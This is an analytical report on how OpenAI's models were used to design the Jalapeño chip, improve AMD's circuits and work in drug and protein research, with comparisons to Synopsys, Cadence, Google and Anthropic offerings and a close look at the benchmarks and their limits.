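OpenAI developed Jalapeño quickly, whether the count is nine months or 16. Custom AI chips normally take several years, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, but that figure covers the whole process from architecture onwards, so it compares better with the 16 months. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, an article on Ho's account of the process, says development took half the typical time. If that refers to the nine months, a typical project would take about 18 months over the same stages. Nine months would be ordinary for the work from RTL freeze to tape-out alone,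 but OpenAI's nine months also include writing the RTL.

### How much of the speed came from AI?

OpenAI attributed the speed to close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and the use of its own models. It did not say how much each contributed.

There are other plausible causes. Ho had helped build several generations of Google's TPU, an AI chip for its data centres, and had earlier co-founded a company that made chip-verification tools, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*. Someone with that background would probably avoid many of the delays that hold up a first chip. Shan and colleagues, who believe that AI accelerated the work, also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. Since Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip, its designers did not have to keep it compatible with an older one.

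The ideal test would have a similar team design a similar chip without the models, to separate their effect from these other factors. Nobody has done this, and it would be extremely expensive. OpenAI also has no earlier chip to compare with. Its second-generation chip, already in development, won't isolate the models' effect, because the engineers will have more experience as well as better models. A cheaper test would be to give comparable circuits to engineers with and without the models and record the hours each group needed. OpenAI has reported how much smaller the circuits became, but not how many hours the models saved.

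The closest thing to an estimate comes from Brockman, who said earlier on OpenAI's own podcast that the models had achieved "massive area reductions" and found optimisations that would have taken human designers weeks, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. But he thought people could have found them too, given more time. When the engineers looked at a change afterwards, they tended to say it had already been on their list, as *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) also recounts.

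The weeks saved by faster optimisation are a small part of the total time OpenAI says it saved. If a typical project takes 18 months and Jalapeño took nine, the total saving was about 39 weeks. If faster optimisation saved six weeks, for example, it would account for about 15% of that. The models may have saved more time in verification, where OpenAI reports a benefit but gives no figure.

It's also possible that the optimisations did little to bring the tape-out forward. A team with a fixed deadline usually runs out of time before it has tried all its ideas for improving its circuits. With the models, OpenAI's engineers could try more of them before the RTL freeze. The benefit would then be a better chip on the same date, which fits OpenAI's statement that the smaller circuits let it add computing power "on schedule". Brockman's concession does not make this less valuable to a customer,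 since a chip company that already knows what it wants to improve may pay for a model that helps it make those improvements faster.

Ho's account in September was also restrained. Summarising their conversation, Lorica wrote that AI helped compress "parts of the development cycle" to nine months, and that better tools could make expert engineering teams dramatically more productive. Roach wrote that others in the industry had already approached OpenAI to find out how it had done this. They would be buying help for engineers who can choose the right circuits to work on and recognise a bad result, as Ho's team could. An established chipmaker has such engineers, but its circuits have usually been improved over several generations, so a model has fewer improvements left to find. AMD has since tried OpenAI's models under these harder conditions.

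## What does OpenAI offer other chip designers?

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, announced that they were developing GPT-Synopsys, a model for other companies' chip designers that specialises in operating Synopsys's software. The announcement included no performance figures. Leiphone still described the model as under development in late November, so it was very probably not on general sale at the start of December. The evidence that OpenAI's models can improve other companies' circuits comes from a project with the chipmaker AMD and a benchmark on two small processors.

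### What chip-design software does

A large chip has billions of transistors, too many to arrange or check by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA), programs for the work from RTL to the files that go to the factory. Synopsys (2026), for example, sells VCS for simulating a circuit, Fusion Compiler for turning RTL into a layout, and PrimeTime for checking whether signals arrive on time. The last checks before tape-out are called sign-off. A circuit has to work despite heat, cold, drops in voltage and small manufacturing variations, so the programs repeat the timing calculation for many combinations of these conditions.

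These programs produce long reports. Engineers spend much of their day reading them, changing the code or the software's settings, and running everything again, which can take hours for a large circuit. An AI model that did this work competently could save a lot of expensive time, even if it produced no new ideas about circuits.

OpenAI's models have been part of Synopsys's software for some years. Synopsys (2023) built an assistant called Synopsys.ai Copilot on OpenAI models accessed through Microsoft's cloud. Engineers could ask it questions in ordinary language, and it could later write assertions, which are statements about a circuit that should always hold, such as "every request gets a reply within ten clock ticks". According to Tom's Hardware, about 80% of its assertions worked without repairs and about 70% correctly described what the circuit was meant to do. Engineers still had to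 read them all, because a wrong assertion can be worse than none if a faulty circuit satisfies it.

### How GPT-Synopsys would handle a task

With GPT-Synopsys, an engineer sets a goal and the model runs the software, whereas Copilot helped an engineer who was running it. *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, the companies' full announcement on Design & Reuse, describes agents that run the tools, interpret the results, change the design and repeat until they have something for an engineer to review. The goals can include improving power, performance and area, fixing signals that arrive too late, or finishing the verification of a circuit.

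Suppose an engineer wants a circuit to run at 2 GHz and to grow by no more than 2%. At that speed, a signal has 500 picoseconds to get from one register to the next. The model runs synthesis and timing analysis and finds a path that takes 540 picoseconds, which would limit the circuit to about 1.85 GHz. The path is slow because the signal that decides which of two numbers goes into an adder arrives late. The model rewrites the RTL so that two adders compute both possible sums while that signal is still on its way, and the signal then selects one.

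When the model runs the software again, the path takes 480 picoseconds, but the extra adder has made the circuit 3% larger. That exceeds the engineer's limit, so the model has to save some area elsewhere or undo the change and try another. Once the circuit meets both targets, the model checks that it still behaves as before, and gives the engineer the new code and the reports.

Engineers can already get a general model to do something like this by connecting it to their EDA software. OpenAI and Synopsys say their model will be better at it because it will learn to run the tools as an expert would. According to *AI加速晶片開發* (林, 2026), Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said OpenAI will pay Synopsys a subscription to use the tools in training. EDA software is probably good for training a model because each run returns measurements, such as area or delay, that can serve as a score. In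 many other professions, a company would have to pay experts to grade the model's attempts.

Ghazi also said that the model's output must pass sign-off in Synopsys's conventional software, and that engineers will approve the final design. This is an important safeguard because the timing program calculates delays independently of what the model reports. But sign-off can only test a design against the requirements people have specified. If an engineer forgets to specify that a circuit must handle a sudden pause in its input, the model and the software may not catch the omission.

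### The terms

The multi-year agreement makes the two companies "preferred partners", which is weaker than exclusivity. OpenAI licenses Synopsys's tools to develop the model, and the companies will sell it together and share the revenue. Customers will get the computing power, the model and the software licences as one service. OpenAI will host the service, which will connect to Synopsys's agent platform, Autopilot, and work with agent systems that customers have built themselves. The announcement doesn't include a price or release date.

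Ghazi expects the arrangement to add to Synopsys's business rather than reduce it. That is plausible, because chip companies usually rent EDA licences according to how many jobs they want to run at once, and an agent that tries 50 versions of a circuit overnight needs more licences than an engineer who tries three. The risk for Synopsys is that customers come to see OpenAI as their main supplier and the EDA tools as something that comes with the model. Investors were not very worried about this. 林 reports that the company's shares rose as much as 7% after the news, though Synopsys also forecast 15% revenue growth for its 2027 financial year, when analysts had expected about 11%.

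A chip company's RTL code is among its most valuable secrets, and the company would have to send it to OpenAI to use GPT-Synopsys. OpenAI and Synopsys promise to encrypt customers' data in storage and in transit and not to train the model on it. Customers can set how long OpenAI keeps the data and who may see it, and can audit its use. These terms are sensible for ordinary business software, but a chipmaker may want more, since OpenAI now designs chips itself and the model has to work on the design in readable form. Layout work also uses confidential files from the factory, so some customers would need the factory's permission.

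OpenAI had "early technology engagements" under way with leading chip companies at the time of the announcement. 林 describes these as early tests. Neither account identifies the customers or what they are testing.

### What OpenAI's models did for AMD

AMD is the only outside chipmaker for which OpenAI has published results. Leiphone reports that OpenAI's models directly rewrote RTL for parts of AMD's flagship GPU, including circuits for arithmetic, control and moving data. OpenAI says the changes improved power, performance and area by up to 14%, and that the two companies made about a year's worth of engineering progress in less than five months.

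This is more impressive than the savings on Jalapeño because AMD's engineers had been improving these designs for years, while nobody outside OpenAI knows how polished Jalapeño's original circuits were. According to Leiphone, even a gain of 1% or 2% can take a great deal of work at that stage. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on important parts of its next flagship CPU, or general-purpose processor. These smaller gains are a better guide to what a chipmaker with mature designs could expect, because "up to 14%" describes the best result.

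AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacturing, and others into the production files for later versions. This is the strongest evidence in the account. A serious fault in a flagship GPU could delay AMD by many months, so its engineers would have checked the changes before accepting them. But neither company has published measurements from finished chips, and it isn't clear whether the change behind the 14% figure was among those sent for manufacturing.

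OpenAI and AMD are also closely tied. OpenAI has agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and AMD says that OpenAI's advice on where AI models are heading has shaped its current generation of AI chips. *OpenAI Inks Chip Deal With AMD* (Gonzales, 2025) reported that OpenAI also obtained an option to buy up to 10% of AMD. Both companies therefore gain from good news about the project. This isn't a reason to disbelieve the results, but other chipmakers can't assume that they would get the same help, because AMD had a research collaboration with OpenAI, while GPT-Synopsys customers will be buying a service.

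#### How AMD and OpenAI checked the new circuits

After each rewrite, OpenAI used Synopsys's EDA tools to check that the circuit still behaved correctly, then measure its power, performance and area. According to Synopsys (2026), AMD already relied on Synopsys's technology for its MI455X GPU, including machines that imitate a chip so that programmers can start work before it exists. The models could therefore be used with tools from a supplier whose software AMD's engineers knew.

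If a rewrite changes only the logic between registers, the software can compare the old and new versions one piece at a time and prove that both give the same output for every input. If the rewrite moves or removes registers, the comparison has to cover the circuit's behavior over many clock cycles, as with Jalapeño's multiplier.

Some rewrites depend on certain states never occurring. For example, a controller with three modes might store the current mode in two bits, which can represent four values, so one value is unused. If the software can prove that the controller never reaches this value from its starting state, the model can remove the logic that handles it. Without the proof, the value might still appear, and the smaller circuit might then behave unpredictably.

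Arithmetic with decimals and very large numbers also causes trouble, because the circuit has to round its results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, since the format can't represent the next whole number. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2, and adding that gives 16,777,218. A model that rearranges the additions to save chip area may change the answer. Engineers must decide whether they need exactly the old result or will accept any result within a stated error.

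OpenAI has not described which of these checks it ran for AMD, how it matched the states of the old and new circuits, or how many versions the models tried for each one that AMD kept. A chipmaker would particularly want to know the last number, because if the models needed thousands of attempts, each using an hour of licensed software, it could save engineers' time but spend a lot on licences and computing.

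#### Why the GPU is not 14% faster

The 14% is the best result on part of the chip, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of it came from power, speed or area. If all of it were a power saving in a circuit that used 5% of the GPU's power, the GPU would use 0.7% less power. If all of it were speed, the GPU might not run faster, because circuits that share a clock can run only as fast as the slowest one. Many AI tasks also depend more on how quickly data arrives from memory than on how quickly the GPU can calculate.

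The figure could also combine several smaller gains. Engineers sometimes divide performance by power and area to get one score. A circuit that was 4% faster, used 4% less power and took up 5% less area would score about 14% better. That would be a good result, but it would disappoint a buyer who expected a 14% faster circuit.

Some of the gain may also disappear during layout, as it could have on Jalapeño, and speeding up one path can leave another as the slowest. AMD's engineers presumably checked this for the changes they sent to the factory, so the doubt applies mainly to candidates not yet sent.

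### OpenAI's processor benchmark

On 18 November, OpenAI published the AMD results alongside its own test of whether its models could design a whole processor core, the part of a processor that carries out instructions. For the test, it chose PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small cores that anyone can download. Both use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

Leiphone describes two kinds of task. In one, a model receives the existing RTL and tries to make the core faster. In the other, it receives only a written specification and a template for the core's connections, and has to design the rest. OpenAI scored 9,881 runs. A design got zero if it failed the functional checks or took up more than 16 times the original core's area. Every other design's score depended on its clock speed, as estimated with the free synthesis program Yosys, and on how many instructions it completed per clock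 cycle when running programs the model had not seen.

Both measurements matter because a designer can easily improve one at the expense of the other. A core that completes 0.25 instructions per cycle at 400 MHz completes 100 million instructions a second. A more elaborate core might complete 0.8 per cycle at 300 MHz, or 240 million a second, which is 2.4 times as fast. If its clock speed fell to 100 MHz, however, it would complete only 80 million a second and be slower than the original.

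Leiphone reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the higher average scores on both cores with similar budgets of about 112,000 tokens. OpenAI's summary refers to GPT-6 Astra, which may be the name of the family. Successive generations of models generally did better when designing a core from the specification than when modifying an existing one.

That last result is less encouraging for chip companies than it sounds. Most of them start a new chip from an old one, as AMD did, because they have already tested the old design and written software for it. The specification could also omit a core's performance counters, which record what the core is doing, or some additional instructions. Part of the advantage of starting afresh may therefore come from building fewer features than the originals had.

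The area limit was generous too. PicoRV32 was designed to be small rather than fast, so a model that may use up to 16 times the area has obvious ways to speed it up. A phone maker paying for every square millimetre would reject many designs that scored well. The clock speeds were estimated before layout, so they left out the real wire lengths. The benchmark is useful for comparing models and showing that they can reorganise a whole processor, but a company would need a stricter test before using one of the designs in a product.

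### A processor that slowed down after the test

A University of Tokyo project shows how a performance test can mislead even when the processor gives correct answers. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) had AI agents turn a very simple RISC-V core into a much more complex one. A GPT model or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated the work, and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote and analysed much of the code. The agents could test designs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another circuit.

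At one point the agents added a better system for predicting which instructions would come next. The modified core used fewer clock cycles than its predecessor over ten rounds of CoreMark, a standard processor test, but 9.98% more over 8,000 rounds. It was 2.62% better from round 2 to round 237, then entered a slower state at round 238 and did not recover. Even a 200-round test would therefore have made the modified core look better.

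The fault was in how the core handled memory. To save time, this type of processor may read a value from memory before earlier writes have finished. If one of those writes then changes the value, the processor has to repeat the read. It records which reads went wrong and delays them next time. In the modified core, one repeated read could leave an entry that made that read wait until all earlier writes had finished. Since the read now always waited, it never went wrong again, so the core never got the information it needed to switch to a shorter wait, which would have been enough. Meanwhile, the waiting read took up a place that other instructions needed.

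An agent traced the cause by measuring the rounds one by one. Clearing the entry, instead of recording the long wait, removed the sudden slowdown in a test of 400 rounds. The agents had created the fault as well as repaired it, while a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. For three changes in the final core, including this repair, Itoh and Kadomoto recorded only 11 messages from the person to the coordinating agent, though they don't claim the records are complete.

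The agents caught the problem because they could run long tests quickly on an FPGA. A full CoreMark run took 24.5 minutes there, including the time to load the design, compared with 3.91 hours in simulation. Commercial chips are far larger, and the programs they run last much longer than CoreMark, so a similar fault could be harder to find. Checks that compare only the answers would miss it, since the slow core's answers were right. If AMD's circuits behave exactly as before on every clock tick, they can't have this fault, but a model that redesigns a whole core, as in OpenAI's benchmark, could easily introduce it.

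The finished Tokyo core also shows why a single number doesn't summarize a processor well. It scored 5.61 on the CoreMark benchmark for each megahertz of clock speed, 12% above the published figure for NaxRiscv, an open-source core. But NaxRiscv runs at 155 MHz and the Tokyo core at 130 MHz, so NaxRiscv completes more rounds of the benchmark each second, about 778 compared with 731. NaxRiscv also uses fewer than half as many of the FPGA's basic logic elements. Its published result comes from a faster grade of FPGA, which explains some of the difference in clock speed but none of the difference in size.

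### Who else offers AI for chip design?

Synopsys is OpenAI's partner and also a competitor of sorts. Around the time it announced GPT-Synopsys, it introduced its own agents for long engineering tasks and the Autopilot platform, according to Design & Reuse's news list. It also signed an agreement with Amazon that covers AI-powered engineering. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Synopsys in December 2025, and the two agreed to work together on faster design software and AI agents. A company that already rents Synopsys's tools may therefore be able to get an agent from Synopsys without using OpenAI's specialised model.

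Cadence, Synopsys's main rival in EDA, has used machine learning to tune chip layouts since 2021. In 2025 it bought ChipStack, a start-up whose agents help engineers verify circuits. Many chip companies use software from both Cadence and Synopsys. A model trained to operate Synopsys's tools would be less useful to an engineer who runs timing checks in Cadence's, unless OpenAI also trains it on those.

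General models are another alternative. *LATCH* (2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could raise the clock speed of FPGA designs, and compared them with a conventional program that followed fixed rules. On the five designs used for development, the rules raised the speed by 21% to 91%, and the best attempt by any model raised it by 21% to 102%. The models were clearly ahead on one design, a processor that went from 48 MHz to about 97 MHz, and the rules were clearly ahead on another. On the other three, the gap was half a percentage point or less.

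No single model came first on all five designs, so a customer had little reason to prefer OpenAI's for this job. The models did best overall when the researchers also gave them a store of knowledge about the task. This gives some support to the idea behind GPT-Synopsys, that expertise in the tools matters as well as general ability. But it also suggests that a company might get much of the benefit by giving a cheap general model good notes. The results may not carry over to sign-off for a commercial chip, which is harder than adjusting an FPGA design, and the models tested were small and inexpensive. A direct comparison would run GPT-Synopsys and a general model on the same circuits, with the same tools and budget, and measure the designs after layout.

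Google has used AI to design its own chips for longer than OpenAI has. Its AlphaChip system has helped arrange the large blocks in several generations of TPU. In May 2025 Google also reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on its Gemini models, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised, and that the change would go into an upcoming TPU. OpenAI's models later did similar work for Jalapeño and AMD.

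Chip designers can use Anthropic's models in the same way as OpenAI's general ones, and the Tokyo team used an Anthropic model to direct other agents. According to Axios, Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to build its own chip-design team. The team would design chips for Anthropic, but the company could also learn from the work where its models help, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño.

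## What does OpenAI offer life-science companies, and what has it achieved?

OpenAI sells drug companies and laboratories GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, along with software that connects it to scientific databases and tools. GPT-Rosalind was available as a preview when Friar spoke on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI ended the preview three days later. OpenAI's models have done well in laboratory experiments, though most of these used models other than GPT-Rosalind, and none has led to an approved drug.

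### The Rosalind products

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model with a deeper understanding of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics, and more skill with scientific tools. At first only approved business customers in the United States could use it. On 3 June OpenAI released a new version, now called GPT-Rosalind-5.5, based on the general model GPT-5.5. It also opened the preview to organisations in other countries.

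Customers can use GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT, in Codex or through the API. OpenAI also offers a free Codex plug-in that connects to more than 50 databases, literature sources and biology tools. A scientist can use it to ask which genes play a part in a disease, look up the structure of a protein that one of them encodes, and find published studies of that protein, without learning how to search each database. Another free plug-in processes raw data from DNA and RNA sequencing machines. Anyone can use both plug-ins with OpenAI's general models, but only approved organisations can use them with GPT-Rosalind. Rosalind Workbench, which is still a preview according to OpenAI's *Rosalind* product page, puts the same kinds of tools in one workspace for scientists who don't use Codex.

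GPT-Rosalind has cost $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes since 5 October, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026). Reading 2 million tokens of papers and data and writing 200,000 would cost $15, which is very little compared with a scientist or an experiment. A second model, gpt-rosalind-discovery, appeared on OpenAI's price list in October at the same rates, with no explanation of how it differs.

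OpenAI is also moving beyond research. On 20 October it announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose agents help pharmaceutical companies manage drug development (Mills, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, 2026). The chemists, safety specialists, factories and contractors involved in a drug programme often keep their records in separate systems. OpenAI plans to combine Orchestra's technology with Rosalind. It did not disclose the price, but Orchestra had raised only about $20 million (AiSeek, *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million*, 2026).

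### What customers say they use

At launch, OpenAI said it was working with the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, biological researchers at the Allen Institute, and Thermo Fisher to apply GPT-Rosalind to their research. Thermo Fisher had already adopted Frontier. OpenAI did not say which tasks each organization had given GPT-Rosalind.

OpenAI's partnership with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, starts with programmes in research, manufacturing and commercial operations, and follows OpenAI agreements with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*. In June, OpenAI said in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* that Novo's researchers were using AI to analyse complex datasets, find patterns and test hypotheses. Mishal Patel, who leads AI in Novo's research division,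 welcomed "the opportunity to explore" how GPT-Rosalind could support drug discovery. Novo's chief executive, Mike Doustdar, expects the partnership to speed up research and business operations, according to a quote on OpenAI's product page.

These statements suggest that Novo is still finding out where the model helps. Neither executive says how many scientists use it or how much time it has saved.

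### Where a model can save time

A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a target to US approval. The target is usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then alter the molecule until it is potent, reasonably safe and able to reach the right part of the body. After tests in cells and animals, the company tries the drug in people, usually in three phases of increasing size, and submits the results to a regulator.

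A language model can help with the reading, analysis and writing at every stage. It can compare the genetic evidence for several targets, suggest changes to a molecule, or work out why an experiment failed. Later, it can check whether a company's evidence is likely to satisfy the regulator.

OpenAI gives an example of the last task in its June announcement. A fictional company has a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which boys lack a muscle protein called dystrophin. The therapy makes muscles produce a shortened version. To show that the therapy works, the company stained muscle samples with an antibody that attaches to one end of dystrophin, but the shortened version lacks that end. According to the sample answer, the stain may therefore be showing natural dystrophin that some patients' muscles still make, and the company should use an antibody that attaches only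 to the new protein. A company that learned this before meeting the regulator could avoid months of delay.

But somebody would still have to repeat the staining. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and a trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with five before trials and seven for trials and regulatory review. If AI halved the first period, the company would save two and a half years. One analysis, reported in Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026), estimated that AI tools could shorten the clinical phases by more than 20%. That would save about another year and a half, so the drug would still take about eight years.

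AI could do more by helping companies choose better drugs. Only one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). If better targets raised that to 15%, a company would need to test about seven drugs for each success instead of ten. It will take years to find out whether this is happening, because drugs fail late in development.

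### How good is GPT-Rosalind?

OpenAI compared the June version with GPT-5.5 on several tests of its own:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Reduction in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench (designing drug molecules) | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% |
| GeneBench (long analyses of genetic data) | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% |
| LabWorkBench (predicting and fixing laboratory results) | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% |

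On its product page, OpenAI presents these results more favorably, as a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench. This is consistent with the table, where GPT-Rosalind scored about 6% higher with 31% fewer tokens (1.06 / 0.69 ≈ 1.53). Nearly all of the improvement comes from using fewer tokens, as the share of problems solved rose only from 20.4% to 21.6%.

The gain on laboratory work is more useful, and OpenAI tested it on private data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But the margins are small enough that a new general model could overtake GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI has released several stronger general models since GPT-5.5. OpenAI promises approved customers the latest Rosalind models, which will have to keep improving to justify a separate product.

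In April, OpenAI had also tested the first version with Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies. The model had to predict what unpublished RNA sequences do and write new ones, and OpenAI compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. Counting the best of ten submissions, it ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on writing sequences. Taking the best of ten makes a big difference. If a single attempt had a 20% chance of beating a given expert score, the best of ten would beat it 89% of the time. Only a laboratory that can test all ten gets the full benefit.

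The largest published use of GPT-Rosalind came in October. Scientists at the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research had disrupted 1,947 disease-related genes in mouse brains and measured gene activity in about 7.7 million cells. Nearly 2,000 GPT-Rosalind agents then compared the measurements with the scientific literature in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). The researchers estimated that the same comparison would take one person several months to a year, but nobody timed a person doing it.

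Experts who did not know which system had written each report preferred the work of the many agents in 75% of evaluations. In the largest workload comparison, a single agent found 11 references, while the group found more than 700. These results are good evidence for using many agents on a job this size, but they don't show how GPT-Rosalind compares with a scientist or a rival model. GPT-Rosalind's explanations also need testing. For example, when the scientists disrupted DCTN1, a gene involved in a rare brain disease called Perry syndrome, genes that make cholesterol became more active. GPT-Rosalind suggested that the movement of cholesterol within cells might be involved. This may be worth checking in a laboratory, but it could be wrong.

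### Proteins that turn skin cells into stem cells

OpenAI's most impressive biological result came before GPT-Rosalind. In 2025 it worked with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that studies ageing, on the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell into a stem cell. Such cells could one day replace damaged tissue, but the natural proteins typically convert fewer than 0.1% of cells and can take three weeks or more.

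OpenAI built a model for the job, GPT-4b micro, by taking a small version of GPT-4o and training it mostly on protein sequences, along with some biological text and protein-structure data. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how Retro's scientists used the model to propose new versions of one factor, SOX2, and tested them in human skin and connective-tissue cells. More than 30% of the proposals were better than natural SOX2 at switching on the markers of a stem cell. They differed from it by more than 100 of its 317 amino acids on average. Conventional methods of improving proteins usually change only a few amino acids at a time and typically succeed less than 10% of the time.

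The team then redesigned another factor, KLF4. Fourteen of the new versions beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 experiment, a success rate of nearly 50%. When experts had earlier tried to improve KLF4, one of their 19 changes worked.

OpenAI's headline figure is that the new proteins raised the markers more than 50-fold. That ratio is less informative than it sounds, because on day 10 the researchers could not detect two of the late markers in cells treated with the natural proteins, and even a small rise from near zero can produce a very large ratio. A 50-fold increase in markers also doesn't mean 50 times as many usable stem cells.

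The follow-up tests are more convincing. The team used a different delivery method and cells from three donors over 50, and more than 30% of the cells showed important markers within a week. The resulting stem cells had normal chromosomes and could develop into all three basic types of tissue. In a separate test, cells given the new proteins showed less DNA damage than cells given the natural ones, but the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.04).

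These results all came from experiments in laboratory dishes, so they don't show that the proteins are safe or effective in patients. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro, though OpenAI says its research team formed the collaboration. OpenAI developed GPT-4b micro for research and has not made it broadly available, so drug companies can't buy it.

### A robot laboratory and a contest

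In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. They used cell-free synthesis, in which scientists take the protein-making machinery out of cells and put it in a liquid with DNA and a mixture of chemicals. The choice of mixture matters a great deal, and there are far too many to try them all.

GPT-5 proposed recipes, Ginkgo's robots mixed them and measured the results, and the model used the results to propose the next recipes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls this an autonomous laboratory. 张's *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制* reports that the result beat a standard Michael Jewett's group at Stanford had set six months earlier.

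Jewett objected that the robots had run about 30,000 experiments, while students in the Stanford laboratory had done 1,231 by hand. With 24 times as many attempts, a much less capable system might also have found a cheaper recipe. To measure what GPT-5 contributed, Ginkgo would have to give a human expert or a conventional optimisation program the same robots and number of experiments.

That was the idea behind a contest that Ginkgo planned for September. Jewett would compete alone against a team of OpenAI's agents, and Ginkgo's robots would carry out both sides' experiments. The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest* says the two sides would design proteins, but 张 says they design recipes for making three proteins that Ginkgo chooses. The first is a fluorescent protein common in laboratories, and the winner is whoever makes the most at the lowest cost. The later proteins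 are harder, and the judging includes whether they fold correctly, which is essential in a drug.

Ginkgo called off the match just before the first round, due on 14 September. OpenAI had just announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, and Ginkgo did not want to add to scientists' anxiety about AI. It reopened the contest to any scientist, alone or in a team, with rounds from mid-October to the end of the year. There is no final result yet, and the eventual result won't be a clean comparison of people with AI, because under the original rules Jewett could use any AI tool on the market and OpenAI could use models it had not released.

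### Designing proteins that bind to a target

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing or blocking what it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes an attempt to design minibinders, small proteins that do this. OpenAI gave the general model GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins. The model considered how a new protein might fit against each one, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. Specialist biology models chose the amino acids for the shapes and selected the most promising designs, which the protein company Onava made and tested.

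Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 bound to IL-17A and only one to TrkA.

RFdiffusion, a specialist model from 2023, achieved 19% overall with 95 designs for each of five targets. Newer specialist models do better still. *Latent-X* (2025) reports 10% to 64% for the Latent-X model, depending on the target. Biohub, a research organisation, reports 36% to 88% for designs made with its model.

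| System | What designed the proteins' shapes | Share of minibinders that bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | A general model | 10.9% |
| RFdiffusion | A specialist model | 19% |
| Claude, with specialist models | Specialist models that Claude chose and ran | 26.8% |
| Latent-X | A specialist model | 10–64%, by target |
| Biohub's model | A specialist model | 36–88%, by target |

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the laboratories tested different targets. OpenAI also points out that the rate depends on how strictly a team filters its designs and on what it counts as binding. But the differences are large, and a company that wants minibinders now would do better with a specialist model. OpenAI's result is still interesting because a general model designed the shapes by reasoning and writing code, and a scientist can tell it in ordinary language how many helices the protein should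 have or which part of the protein should touch the target.

In another experiment, OpenAI's models wrote new amino-acid sequences for existing protein structures. Onava tested 182 new versions of the binding loops in six small antibodies, and 128 (70%) bound their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 66% still bound their targets. The task was easier because the starting proteins were already binders, but it is closer to what drug companies often do, because they may want to make a working antibody more stable or easier to manufacture.

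OpenAI's strongest internal model may improve on the minibinder result Onava got with GPT-6.2. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a given feature, 43.7% of the internal model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Binding is only an early step in developing a drug, which must also avoid affecting other proteins, survive in the body and help the patient.

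### Anthropic and Google

The Claude result in the table comes from Anthropic, which published it in August, three months before OpenAI's. Anthropic's product for scientists, Claude Science, takes a different approach to protein design, in which Claude operates the specialist models rather than replacing them. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) put an expert's working knowledge into one long prompt and let Claude decide where on each target the new protein should attach.

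Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and measured the designs. According to *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026), 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, and Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, Wilke (2026) thought that Claude had done very well by all accounts but did not answer yes. For a drug company, this is stronger evidence than OpenAI's minibinder test because it covers more targets with a higher success rate. A company using Claude can also keep using the best specialist tools. GPT-Rosalind could probably be used in the same way, since its plug-ins also connect to such tools, but OpenAI has not reported an equivalent laboratory test of it.

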